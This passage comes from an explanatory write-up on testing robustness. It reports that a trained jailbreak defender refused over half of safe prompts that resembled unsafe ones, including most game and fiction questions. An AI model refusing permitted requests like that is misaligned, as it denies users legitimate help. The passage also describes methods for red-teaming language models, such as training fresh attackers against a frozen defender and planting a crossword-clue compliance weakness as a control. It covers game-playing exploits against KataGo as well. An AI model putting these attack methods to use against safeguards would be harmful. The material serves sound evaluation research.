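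Part of the improvement may also come from the defender refusing too many safe prompts. After round 1, it answered all 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but only 44% of 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. It refused most questions about games and fiction, which are often used to disguise harmful requests.

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked for forgetting more directly. Its defence is a small separate model that looks up similar past attacks and writes a safety instruction for the chatbot it protects. After the defence was trained further on new attack methods, those methods succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 2.3% of the time, down from 12.5%. The methods from the original training succeeded about as often as before, 3.6% of the time compared with 3.8%.

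The older methods' results on two smaller models also barely changed. The defence stores examples of past attacks in a searchable memory outside the network's weights, which may help it avoid forgetting. Zhang and colleagues also report that attackers and defenders improved steadily from round to round when tested against fixed opponents.

### Whether language models cycle through strategies

There is direct experimental evidence for both forgetting and attacker collapse, though much of it comes from single runs. Neither is a strategy cycle, which requires the attacker to return to an old attack and start the loop again. A defender can forget an attack without the attacker ever trying it again, and a collapsed attacker may stay with one attack.

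None of the studies discussed here reports a complete cycle of this kind in language models. The closest is the code review experiment by Pahwa and colleagues, where giving each policy a single strength rating left much more variation unexplained than sampling noise could account for. They pointed out that something other than a cycle could have caused it.

An attacker that switches back and forth between types of attack isn't enough to establish a cycle either. In Tava's run with a frozen defender, the leading type of attack alternated between hypothetical framing and format transformation, such as asking for the content as a translation or a list. The defender's adaptation can't have caused this, because the defender never changed. Anyone who sees similar switching in a normal run should first repeat the training against a frozen defender. If the attacker still switches at a similar rate,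 there is little reason to attribute the switching to the defender's adaptation.

The lack of reported cycles is only weak evidence that they are rare, because few teams have run tests that would detect them. It takes at least four checkpoints to see a loop through three strategies return to the first, and CHASE ran for three rounds. DACE's cross-play table is evidence against a large cycle in that run, but the run used a replay pool to prevent one. A full cross-play table from a run without replay would be a better test.

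### A clean table covers only its own attackers

In DACE's table, earlier attackers succeed at most 1.88% of the time against later defenders, but outside attackers did much better against the finished Qwen2.5-7B defender. AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest automated single-turn attack in the tests, succeeded 42.8% of the time, down from 75.0% before training. The multi-turn attack X-Teaming succeeded on 79.1% of requests, down from 94.9%.

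These tests were harder partly because X-Teaming gets ten strategies per request and needs only one to work, and partly because DACE's training covered only single-turn attacks. The results also depend on the judge. On plain HarmBench requests with no attacker involved, the judge used in training rated 0.9% of replies harmful, while GPT-4o rated 12.2% harmful. *DACE* acknowledges that its rates are no longer near zero when the judge changes, although its advantage over MAGIC mostly remains. But GPT-4o also judged AutoDAN-Turbo's attacks, so the increase from 12.2% to 42.8% comes from the attack, not the judge.

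Every cross-play table should include an untrained attacker, because even a simple attacker can expose weaknesses that the defender's training partner misses. DACE's final attacker succeeded against its own defender 5.3% of the time, while the untrained attacker succeeded 10.3% of the time with the same requests and judge. Each attacker was tested on 600 requests, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper takes the 5.3% as a sign of a strong defence, and the final attacker's success against other models supports this. But the defender also seems to have adapted to its partner's style, since it did worse against a generally weaker attacker.

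The highest rate in a defender's column is only a lower bound on its worst case. Attackers from one training run may share blind spots, and none of them trained against the final defender after it stopped changing. Adding outside attackers can reveal more failures, but low rates across any number of attackers can't rule out an attack that none of them uses.

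## Train a fresh attacker against the frozen defender

A cross-play table covers only attackers that already exist. The central test of a robustness claim is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it.

A frozen defender is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker therefore has an ordinary one-player learning problem, and the two players can't cycle by adapting to each other. The best policy in that problem is, by definition, the best response to the defender. Timbers and colleagues use this approach to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation.

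Apart from sampling error, the estimate can be wrong in only one direction. For any attacker A and defender D,

success rate of A against D ≤ worst case of D = value of the game + exploitability of D.

In the three-attack game, suppose the tester freezes a defender that always uses defence 3. A fresh attacker that learns attack 1 succeeds 65% of the time, which is the true worst case. If the attacker learns only attack 3, it succeeds 5% of the time, and the tester might conclude that the defender is excellent. The measured rate is a lower bound on the worst case, so a high rate is strong evidence of a weakness, but a low rate is weak evidence of robustness because the attacker may have been poor.

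The tester has to subtract the value of the game from the worst case to get exploitability. In two-player poker, the value is zero if the players keep swapping seats, so the attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. For a chatbot, the value is unknown, so the tester can report only the worst case found so far.

### Exact best responses in limit poker

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, researchers can compute the best response exactly. The game has about 10^14 decision points, and the standard calculation visits all of them. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) showed how to avoid much of that work. The method steps through the bets and shared cards, which both players can see, and evaluates all possible private hands together at each step. Different computers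 can work on different branches. The answer is exact because the program under test has a fixed strategy, so the calculation can look up what it would do with every hand.

Such calculations exposed weaknesses in programs that had looked very strong. Polaris beat human professionals in 2008, but a perfect opponent could win roughly a quarter of a bet per game from it, according to lecture slides from Swarthmore College.

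*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported that the game was "essentially weakly solved". Its program, Cepheus, took about 900 processor-years to compute. An opponent playing the best response to Cepheus wins less than 0.001 big blinds per hand, compared with 0.75 against a player who folds every hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

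In the University of Alberta's *poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Bowling explains that someone could play the perfect counter-strategy to the program for 70 years, 12 hours a day and 200 hands an hour, and still not be sure of being ahead. If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, the average over those roughly 61 million hands has a standard error of 0.00064 big blinds per hand. The player would need to average about 0.00105 big blinds per hand to be 95% confident of being ahead, and the expected win is 0.00099.

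### Tournament winners that lose to a simple attack

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any number of chips and has more than 10^160 decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response to a program that plays it. For years, developers could only test their programs by playing them against each other, and the best ones looked almost equal. The top three in the 2016 computer poker competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other.

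*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested such programs with a much simpler attacker called local best response. It needs no training, but it can query the program for the action it would take with each of the 1,326 possible private hands. It works out how likely each hand is from the program's actual bets. It then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

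Suppose there are 10 chips in the pot and the attacker considers betting 10 more. It calculates that the program would fold 60% of the time, and that it would itself win 30% of the hands in which the program calls. The expected gain is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5.6 chips,

so the bet is better than folding even though it usually loses when the program calls.

The table shows how many big blinds this attacker won per hand under different restrictions on its bets. A hand has four betting rounds, and "late" means the attacker only checked or called in the first two.

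| Options allowed to the attacker | Hyperborean 2013 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | "Full cards" program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| Two bet sizes, late | 4.04 | 4.02 | 2.60 | −0.54 |
| 56 bet sizes, throughout | 0.62 | 0.76 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| 56 bet sizes, late | 5.06 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 2.40 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in direct play, yet this attacker won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Each of the competition programs lost more than four times as much to the attacker as it would have lost by folding every hand.

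The programs were close to equilibrium in a simplified version of poker, but not in the full game. Their developers had simplified it by grouping similar hands together and allowing only a few bet sizes. The simplified version almost always included the two bet sizes in the second row, so the large losses there come mainly from the grouping of hands.

The "full cards" program doesn't group hands and played a slightly smaller version of the game. The first two attacks lost money against it, so a tester who ran only those would have passed it. Even an exact best response limited to the same few bets would have won only 0.09 per hand. But an attacker that could use bet sizes the program wasn't prepared for won 2.40 per hand, more than three times what the program would lose by always folding.

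Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) report in *Student of Games* that their program beats local best response by 0.43 big blinds per hand, and that the attack failed to find an exploit. But their attacker could only fold or call, and the "full cards" program did equally well against it. This test therefore can't show that Student of Games is more robust, though it may well be much more robust because it computes a new solution during play.

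The table also shows that the attack fell short of a best response. A best response can't do worse when it has more options, yet the attack won far less from Hyperborean with 56 bet sizes available throughout the hand than when it could only fold or call. It bet too much too early, and the extra bet sizes helped only once Lisý and Bowling made it wait before betting.

### Attackers that learn

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced this rule with a neural network trained on games against the frozen opponent to predict which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The attacker uses the network to search ahead, as AlphaZero does, so the method also works in other games.

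They trained their own versions of AlphaZero for chess and Go and attacked saved checkpoints. The Go agent was strong enough to win every game against two established Go programs without searching ahead. Yet the attacker learned to beat it, however much search the agent used. The attack took considerably longer to find when the agent searched more, so a tester with a small budget might have concluded that search had fixed the problem.

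The attacker kept playing until the board was nearly full, then both sides passed and the attacker won on points, although the agent had predicted a win for itself until the very end. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero, but the scoring rules in most computer Go environments don't do this. The agent lost under the rules it was playing by, but someone interested in Go between humans might discount the result. The equivalent in a safety test is an attack that succeeds only because the judge scores it wrongly, so the tester has to read the successful attacks as well as count them. Attacks on KataGo, a much stronger program, later raised the same question of whether such wins should count.

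In chess, the attacker beat the agent saved after 50,000 training steps but found no way to beat those saved after 100,000 or more. Those later agents were still beatable, since even at its full strength the agent could beat the chess program Stockfish only up to level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game early on and so had nothing to learn from. The same problem may explain why MAGIC's attacker got weaker during training.

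They also point out that exploitability alone can be a crude measure. A chess player who loses to one brilliant line and a player who always resigns have the same worst case. Likewise, a chatbot that always fails on a single obscure prompt has a worst-case failure rate of 100%, the same as one that fails on every prompt. The amount of training an attacker needs to find a failure helps distinguish the two.

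### Where the attacker starts

The last attacker from the training run may have stopped producing the attacks that would now work, so continuing to train it could miss them. This would take less training than starting fresh, because that attacker already writes good attacks.

Suppose training in the three-attack game ends with attack 3 against defence 3. The last attacker uses attack 3 almost always and one of the others once in 10,000 attempts. If the tester gives it 1,000 attempts, there is a 94% chance that it never succeeds with attack 1 or 2, and without a success, training won't shift it towards either. There is a 72% chance that five runs from this starting point all miss the weakness. A single run of 10,000 attempts would still have a 52% chance of missing it. An attacker that starts by trying all three attacks equally often would find it almost at once.

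The chess result shows that starting the attacker from nothing has the opposite problem. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, started their attacker as a copy of the frozen defender, so it could already play. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players make and break alliances, here without talking. The attacker plays one side against six copies of the defender, so a score of 14.3% (one seventh) means it does no better than they do.

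When the defender is a chatbot, a copy of it may make a poor attacker because it refuses to write harmful prompts. In Self-RedTeam, Llama 3.1 8B refused a quarter of the time when it played the attacker. A tester can reduce this risk by training attackers from several initial models, including a capable one without safety training.

### What the attacker may see

Gray and colleagues tested two main agents. The blueprint imitates human players, and SearchBot improves on the blueprint's moves by searching for an equilibrium each turn. The table shows the scores of three kinds of opponent.

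| Opponent | Against six blueprints | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| Expert humans | 22.5% | 5.7% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | at least 54% | – |
| One-turn search for the best reply to the blueprint | 69.3% | 11.1% |

The humans were the top two finishers at the 2017 world convention, and they played 35 games in total against each agent. They found weaknesses in the blueprint, but the trained attacker scored more than twice as much. The best score came from a program with no training of its own, which used the blueprint to predict everyone else's moves and then chose its best reply. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the blueprint played less randomly in those games. Still, it shows that an attacker's score, which is only a lower bound on how exploitable the defender is, can be far below the true value.

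*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) varied the attacker's access to the defender more deliberately. Each turn, the attacker sampled possible moves, simulated the opponents' replies, and estimated how good the resulting positions were. The strongest version took some of its candidate moves from the defender's policy and used the defender's estimates of who was winning. A weaker version took its moves from a model of human play and its estimates from a separately trained agent, and saw only a few samples of the defender's moves.

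The weaker attack became less effective as the defender trained. The strongest attack hardly changed, and the best attackers still won 48% of the time at the end. Cross-play wouldn't have revealed this, because nearly every checkpoint beat all the earlier ones. A team with only the weaker attack would have seen steady progress towards robustness. In one sense they would have been right, since that attack resembles the play of a person who has faced the agent only a few times.

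The attacker's level of access should depend on the claim. If outsiders can only send prompts, an attack that uses the model's internal calculations overstates what they can do today. But for a claim about every possible attack, the attacker should get all the help available, because withholding it only makes the lower bound looser. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) does this in games small enough to solve exactly. The attackers used in training must learn how the game works, while the one used for evaluation gets the true rules and rewards and calculates the exact best response from them.

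The attacker may know the defender's policy but not the private information or random choices that the game hides from it. Timbers and colleagues therefore let their attacker infer the opponent's cards from its play but never see them. In the three-attack game, an attacker can succeed at most 45% of the time against an equal mix of defences. An attacker who could see which defence had been drawn would succeed 65% of the time, but that figure is not a lower bound on the worst case in the original game.

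The tester must also freeze everything else that affects the defender's replies, including the system prompt, any filters and the sampling temperature, which sets how random the replies are. Anthony and colleagues found their agents more exploitable at low temperatures, so results at one temperature may not apply to a product that runs at another. Some defenders have no single fixed policy. Student of Games' moves can depend on its earlier searches, so Schmid and colleagues built 50 versions of its policy with different random seeds for their small test games and reported the lowest, average and highest exploitability.

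### A defender too expensive to attack

The table has no score for a trained attacker against SearchBot because SearchBot usually needs at least a minute for each move, and reinforcement learning requires a great many moves. Gray and colleagues instead trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot, then trained an attacker against the imitation. The attacker scored at least 42% against it.

They argue that a similar attacker would probably do worse against the real SearchBot, which plays better than its imitation. That is plausible, but it doesn't put an upper limit on SearchBot's exploitability, because it concerns only similar attackers. Only the two humans tried to exploit SearchBot itself, and their 5.7% is weak evidence, given how much of the blueprint's exploitability they had missed.

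Chatbots that reason at length or pass each reply through several filters raise the same difficulty. A tester can train the attacker on a simpler imitation and then run the finished attacks on the real system, which takes far less compute than training against it directly. Any attack that works on the real system counts as a full success. If the attacks fail, the attacker may just have learned to exploit mistakes that only the imitation makes.

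### How many attackers, and how much training

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. They trained a separate attacker for each of the three seats, for a million steps of play each. The attackers won about 1.0 units per round against a barely trained version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. An attacker that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.

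An attacker with a network four times as wide did no better. This makes it less likely that the original network was too small, but both attackers used the same learning algorithm and may have missed the same strategies. Dewey and colleagues call the score a lower bound.

In the two-player version, a trained attacker gave much clearer evidence than expert players did that Solly could be beaten. The experts won 52 of 100 hands, which could easily be luck. The attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands, and its winnings were about four standard errors above zero.

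A tester can also use different algorithms and report the highest score. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) attack their agents with two reinforcement learning methods and a simple one-step search. They also check that further training adds less than 1%. The three methods reached similar scores, so a low result is less likely to be due to a bad run. Neither check is conclusive, because a chess attacker that never wins also stops improving, and three such attackers would get the same score.

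Taking the maximum can also produce false alarms. If ten attackers all have a true success rate of 5% and the tester tries each on 200 requests, the highest measured rate will typically be about 7.4% by chance. The tester should therefore retest the top-scoring attacker on new requests.

There is no standard amount of compute for the attacker. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's AI chips for a day in their chess and Go attacks. A sensible minimum is the compute the attacker received during the original training run, since a fresh attacker with less practice may well be weaker than the one the defender already beats. More is better if real attackers could use more. The tester should also report how the success rate changed as compute increased, because a rate that is still rising at the end is a poor estimate of the worst case.

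### Positive controls

When a fresh attacker fails, the tester needs evidence that it would have succeeded against a weak defender. The tester can get this evidence from a positive control, which checks that the same attacker, with the same budget, can break a defender with a known weakness.

In small games, the control can be exact. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which trains poker agents to exploit weak opponents, reports each score as a fraction of what a perfect opponent would win. Timbers and colleagues made the same comparison for simple players in a large version of poker, where they could calculate the true exploitability. The table shows how much of it each attacker found.

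| Weak player | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each attacker missed about a third of the exploitability of a different very weak player. Local best response does well against a player who always calls because it assumes its opponent will do that. Beating the random player takes more than one step of planning, which only the learned attacker can do. Together, the two attackers found at least 98.9% of the exploitability in every case, so it is worth running attackers that work in different ways.

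Passing an easy control is weak evidence that an attacker can find flaws in a stronger defender. The chess attacker beat the checkpoint from 50,000 steps but found nothing to exploit in later checkpoints that were far from perfect. Dewey and colleagues' early version of Solly has the same limitation as a control. Controls should range from easy to hard, with the hardest about as difficult to break as the defender under test might be.

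For a chatbot, a colleague of the person running the test could plant a weakness in a copy of the defender. For example, the colleague could train the copy to comply with harmful requests written as crossword clues, so that this attack succeeds 90% of the time. The person running the test doesn't know what the weakness is.

| Attack success rate | Copy with the planted weakness | Real defender |
|---|---|---|
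| Test A | 85% | 4% |
| Test B | 6% | 4% |

Both tests gave the real defender a score of 4%. But the attacker in test B would also have given a passing score to a defender that fails 90% of the time, so its result is almost no evidence that the real defender is robust. The result from test A is stronger evidence, but it only shows that the defender probably lacks weaknesses of roughly the same kind and difficulty as the planted one. Planting several different weaknesses would broaden the evidence.

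### Testing both sides with the duality gap

The same test can be run in the other direction, by freezing the attacker and training a fresh defender. Researchers who work on generative adversarial networks (GANs) combine the two into one number. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other much as attackers and defenders do. The number, called the duality gap, is

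(score of the best discriminator against the current generator) − (score of the current discriminator against the best generator),

where a higher score is better for the discriminator. In a zero-sum game, this is the NashConv of the current pair. It is attractive for GANs because their ordinary training scores, like an attacker's success rate, depend on how good the opponent is.

In practice, nobody can find the best discriminator or generator, so testers train each one for a limited time against its frozen opponent. Either search can miss the best response, which makes the estimated gap too small, and it can even be zero when the true gap is large. Suppose one player picks a number y between −1 and 1 and receives y². At y = 0, the slope is zero, so gradient training that starts there never moves, and the estimated gain is zero, although switching to 1 or −1 would gain 1. Nudging the player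 at random before training fixes this example, but not every case where training gets stuck.

The gap may also stay large for reasons other than poor training. In the three-attack game, no pair of single moves is an equilibrium. The gap is 65 − 5 = 60 points for all nine pairs, so it would stay at 60 throughout the training cycle. A GAN can have the same problem if no single generator and discriminator form an equilibrium.

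Finally, the gap combines the weaknesses of both players. If the defender uses the perfect equal mix and the attacker always uses attack 1, the gap is 45 − 5 = 40 points, and all of it is due to the attacker. For a safety claim about the defender, the tester should separately report the first term, which is the fresh attacker's success rate against the frozen defender.

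## See what fresh attackers found in Go

The most complete public example of this test comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained new attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. Their best attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

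In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 version was superhuman with about 128 or more visits per move.

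### Training the attacker

The attacker worked like KataGo but had a smaller network, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40. It started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against the frozen KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it queried KataGo's network for the likely reply. It could do this freely but never saw the network's weights.

A random player loses every game to KataGo, so it may have nothing to learn from. This seems to have happened to Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their attacker against early, weak KataGo checkpoints. The attacker moved on to a stronger checkpoint once it won more than half its games, and after the last checkpoint it faced KataGo with more and more search.

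The first attacker they trained exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind on the official count, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed.

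They repeated the training against the patched KataGo and found a second attack, which also worked without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Second attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Training the second attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one Nvidia V100 chip). Wang and colleagues estimate that this was about 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put it at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, because they estimate that KataGo took more compute to train.

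After about 164 GPU-days, the attacker could beat KataGo without search but almost never won at 4,096 visits. A tester who stopped then would have concluded that search made KataGo safe. But the attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits against the patched KataGo was 65% after 750 GPU-days and 94% after 1,206.

### A ring of stones

Wang and colleagues call the second attack "cyclic" because of a shape on the board. The name has nothing to do with strategies that beat one another in a circle. The attack has three stages:

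1. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. Over many moves, the attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its winning chance at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A human amateur could easily avoid the loss, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

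The attacker also won some games against programs it had never trained against, beating Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

People had more success with the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned it from the game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. The attacker needed access to KataGo's network to find the weakness, but people could then exploit it without that access.

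### Do these wins count?

The attacker is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server, where it played over 2,300 games. That doesn't make KataGo any safer, because KataGo's worst case doesn't depend on how the attacker does against anyone else. The attacker's weakness makes the result more informative, because it shows that the attacker won by exploiting a specific flaw rather than by playing better Go.

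More search helps KataGo but does not stop the attack. Pelrine picked ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had made a losing move against an earlier version of the attacker. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But the final attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

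The dispute about rules concerns the first attack. KataGo would have won many of these games under human scoring, which removes dead stones, and the same is true of the Go attack by Timbers and colleagues. Wang and colleagues reply that they used a standard computer rule set that KataGo had trained on, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. The ring attack avoids the dispute because the attacker actually captures the stones.

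### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, many of which he had edited by hand. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked well against the original attacker, which won none of its 400 games against the May 2023 network when that network used search. But new attackers kept succeeding:

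| KataGo network | Win rate of an earlier attacker | Win rate of the new attacker at 4,096 visits | Further GPU-days to train the new attacker | Its total compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | – | 97% | 2,223 (from scratch) | 10% |
| May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 1,098 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 293 | 9% |

Wang and colleagues trained the first two attackers in the table, and Tseng and colleagues trained the last two. All four used rings. The newest attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search this network needs to be superhuman.

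Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in the December 2023 network. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. A rule against repeating a position then stops it from capturing one back, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and used 6% as much compute as KataGo's training, but it worked much less well against deeper search. After Wu added positions from this attack to the training data, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

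*Beyond the Board*, a summary for a general audience, describes the new attacks as harder to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. That is true of the May 2023 network, against which the attacker reached only a 47% win rate after 1,155 further GPU-days of training. Wang and colleagues guessed from the trend that reaching 90% might take about 10,000 GPU-days. But Tseng and colleagues reached 75% against the May 2024 network with 293 GPU-days, even though that network had received nearly five times as much training on these positions.

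The compute needed for one successful attack is a poor measure of how hard a defender is to break. The 2024 attack took much less compute than the one before it, even though both attackers started from the May 2023 attacker. The 2024 network wasn't necessarily easier to beat, because the newest attacker also did better against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with its predecessor's 27%. Tseng and colleagues think the predecessor had an inefficient training schedule and happened on a type of ring that was hard to improve.

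### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence directly tests whether repeated adversarial training converges. Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended 2022 network and the original attacker. In each round, they trained the defender against the latest attacker, then froze the defender and trained the attacker against it. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

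With at least 16 visits of search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, but with almost no search the defenders remained vulnerable. Their training data still included the games from every previous round, which probably helped them keep beating earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but the old games worked like DACE's replay pool.

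The attackers improved too, and usually beat all the earlier defenders. The cross-play table therefore shows steady progress on both sides, with no sign of a cycle. But the final defender was still not robust after nine rounds. The final attacker won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Whether attacks became costlier to find is less clear:

| Round | GPU-days for the defender | GPU-days for the attacker | Most visits the defender used while the attacker trained |
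|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

From round 4 to round 8, attackers seemed to gain less from their compute. Part of the reason is that Tseng and colleagues strengthened the defender by changing how it chose its moves in training. They also think a poor training schedule wasted about 420 GPU-days in round 4, and they limited the later rounds to save compute.

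The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own defenders, but the round 9 attacker beat all the earlier defenders too, even at high levels of search. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had probably looked strong because their attackers were stuck. A team that stopped after round 8 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that training was converging.

Tseng and colleagues then trained two more attackers against the final defender, without using any of the intermediate defenders. One started from an early checkpoint of the original attacker and the other from its finished version.

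| Attacker | Total compute as a share of the defender's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the early checkpoint | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| From the finished original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% |
| Round 9 attacker | 26% | – | 59% |

At low search, the final defender was no harder to attack than the original KataGo. After 500 GPU-days, the attacker from the early checkpoint won over 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, a tester with only the two new attackers would have measured win rates of 4% and 5% and might have called the defender robust. The round 9 attacker's results show how wrong that would have been, though it had more compute and had trained against the whole series of defenders.

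Training an attacker from a strong player can also fail. Tseng and colleagues started one as a copy of KataGo, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, long enough for other attackers to make clear progress.

Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total, 18 times the 282 used to defend against them, and each new round needs another compute-intensive search. The defence sacrificed some ordinary playing strength, since the undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits.

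### A different architecture

KataGo and the other programs that lost to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging a group's safety, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

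The new program took 563 GPU-days to train from scratch and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker, which hadn't trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, where Tseng and colleagues estimate that the program is slightly superhuman. This further training alone took 73% as much compute as training the program had.

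Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the vulnerability, though a much deeper transformer might do better. A small convolutional network trained the same way became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may have helped a little. Tseng and colleagues also cite ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs that handled ring positions better but still failed on some.

### Why self-play left the weakness

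The simplest explanation is that self-play almost never produces these positions. Rings are rare in normal Go, so KataGo loses hardly any training games by misjudging them. The first attack fits this explanation well. After its last move in those games, KataGo predicted that it would win by 134 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86. The attacker's network, which had trained on such positions, predicted the results accurately.

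But rarity can't explain why rings still worked after nine rounds in which 18% of the defender's games were against ring attackers. The defender learned to handle the rings it had seen, but attackers succeeded again by changing the ring's size, its location or the shape of the group inside it. A human would see these as the same trick. The fixes generalised too little, as they did for the jailbreaks in *The Evaluation Game*.

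There is good evidence that the networks misevaluate rings in particular. On a small 11 by 11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a ring position in which Black was winning. Their transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning, but only 2% after they changed one stone to break the ring. Wang and colleagues found similar errors in KataGo and traced them to a few channels in one layer of its network, which training on ring positions also changed. Wu hypothesizes that information travels round the ring without the network detecting that it has returned to the start. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

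Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause, because an opponent with the same strength and blind spots gives a program little reason to explore. Their transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as self-play made it stronger, which fits this idea. However, the nine rounds added a very different opponent, but that wasn't enough. All the attackers in those rounds used rings, so a more varied population might do better. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods such as PSRO and the one behind DeepNash, but didn't test them.

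Finally, the results are non-transitive. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a novice, and the novice beats the attacker. If the attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo and the other two results are certain, the equilibrium mix is 34% attacker, 34% KataGo and 32% novice. This cycle is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top idea that cycles become rare at high skill, unless the attacker counts as a weak player.

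Training didn't cycle through this loop, though. KataGo never had a defence against rings that it later lost, and self-play wouldn't produce a player as odd as the attacker. Go also has no hidden information, so no opponent could exploit a perfect player. The loop exists because KataGo has a flaw, and calling the game non-transitive doesn't explain where the flaw came from.

The most likely explanation combines the first two. The networks learned a faulty way of judging groups, and self-play rarely reached the positions that would have exposed it. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, asked whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could fix, or so many errors that there will always be another exploit to find. The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the successful attacks exploit one broad flaw, but that flaw survived almost a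 year and a half of targeted training, up to the May 2024 network, and the gift attack shows that it isn't the only one.

### KataGo's newer networks

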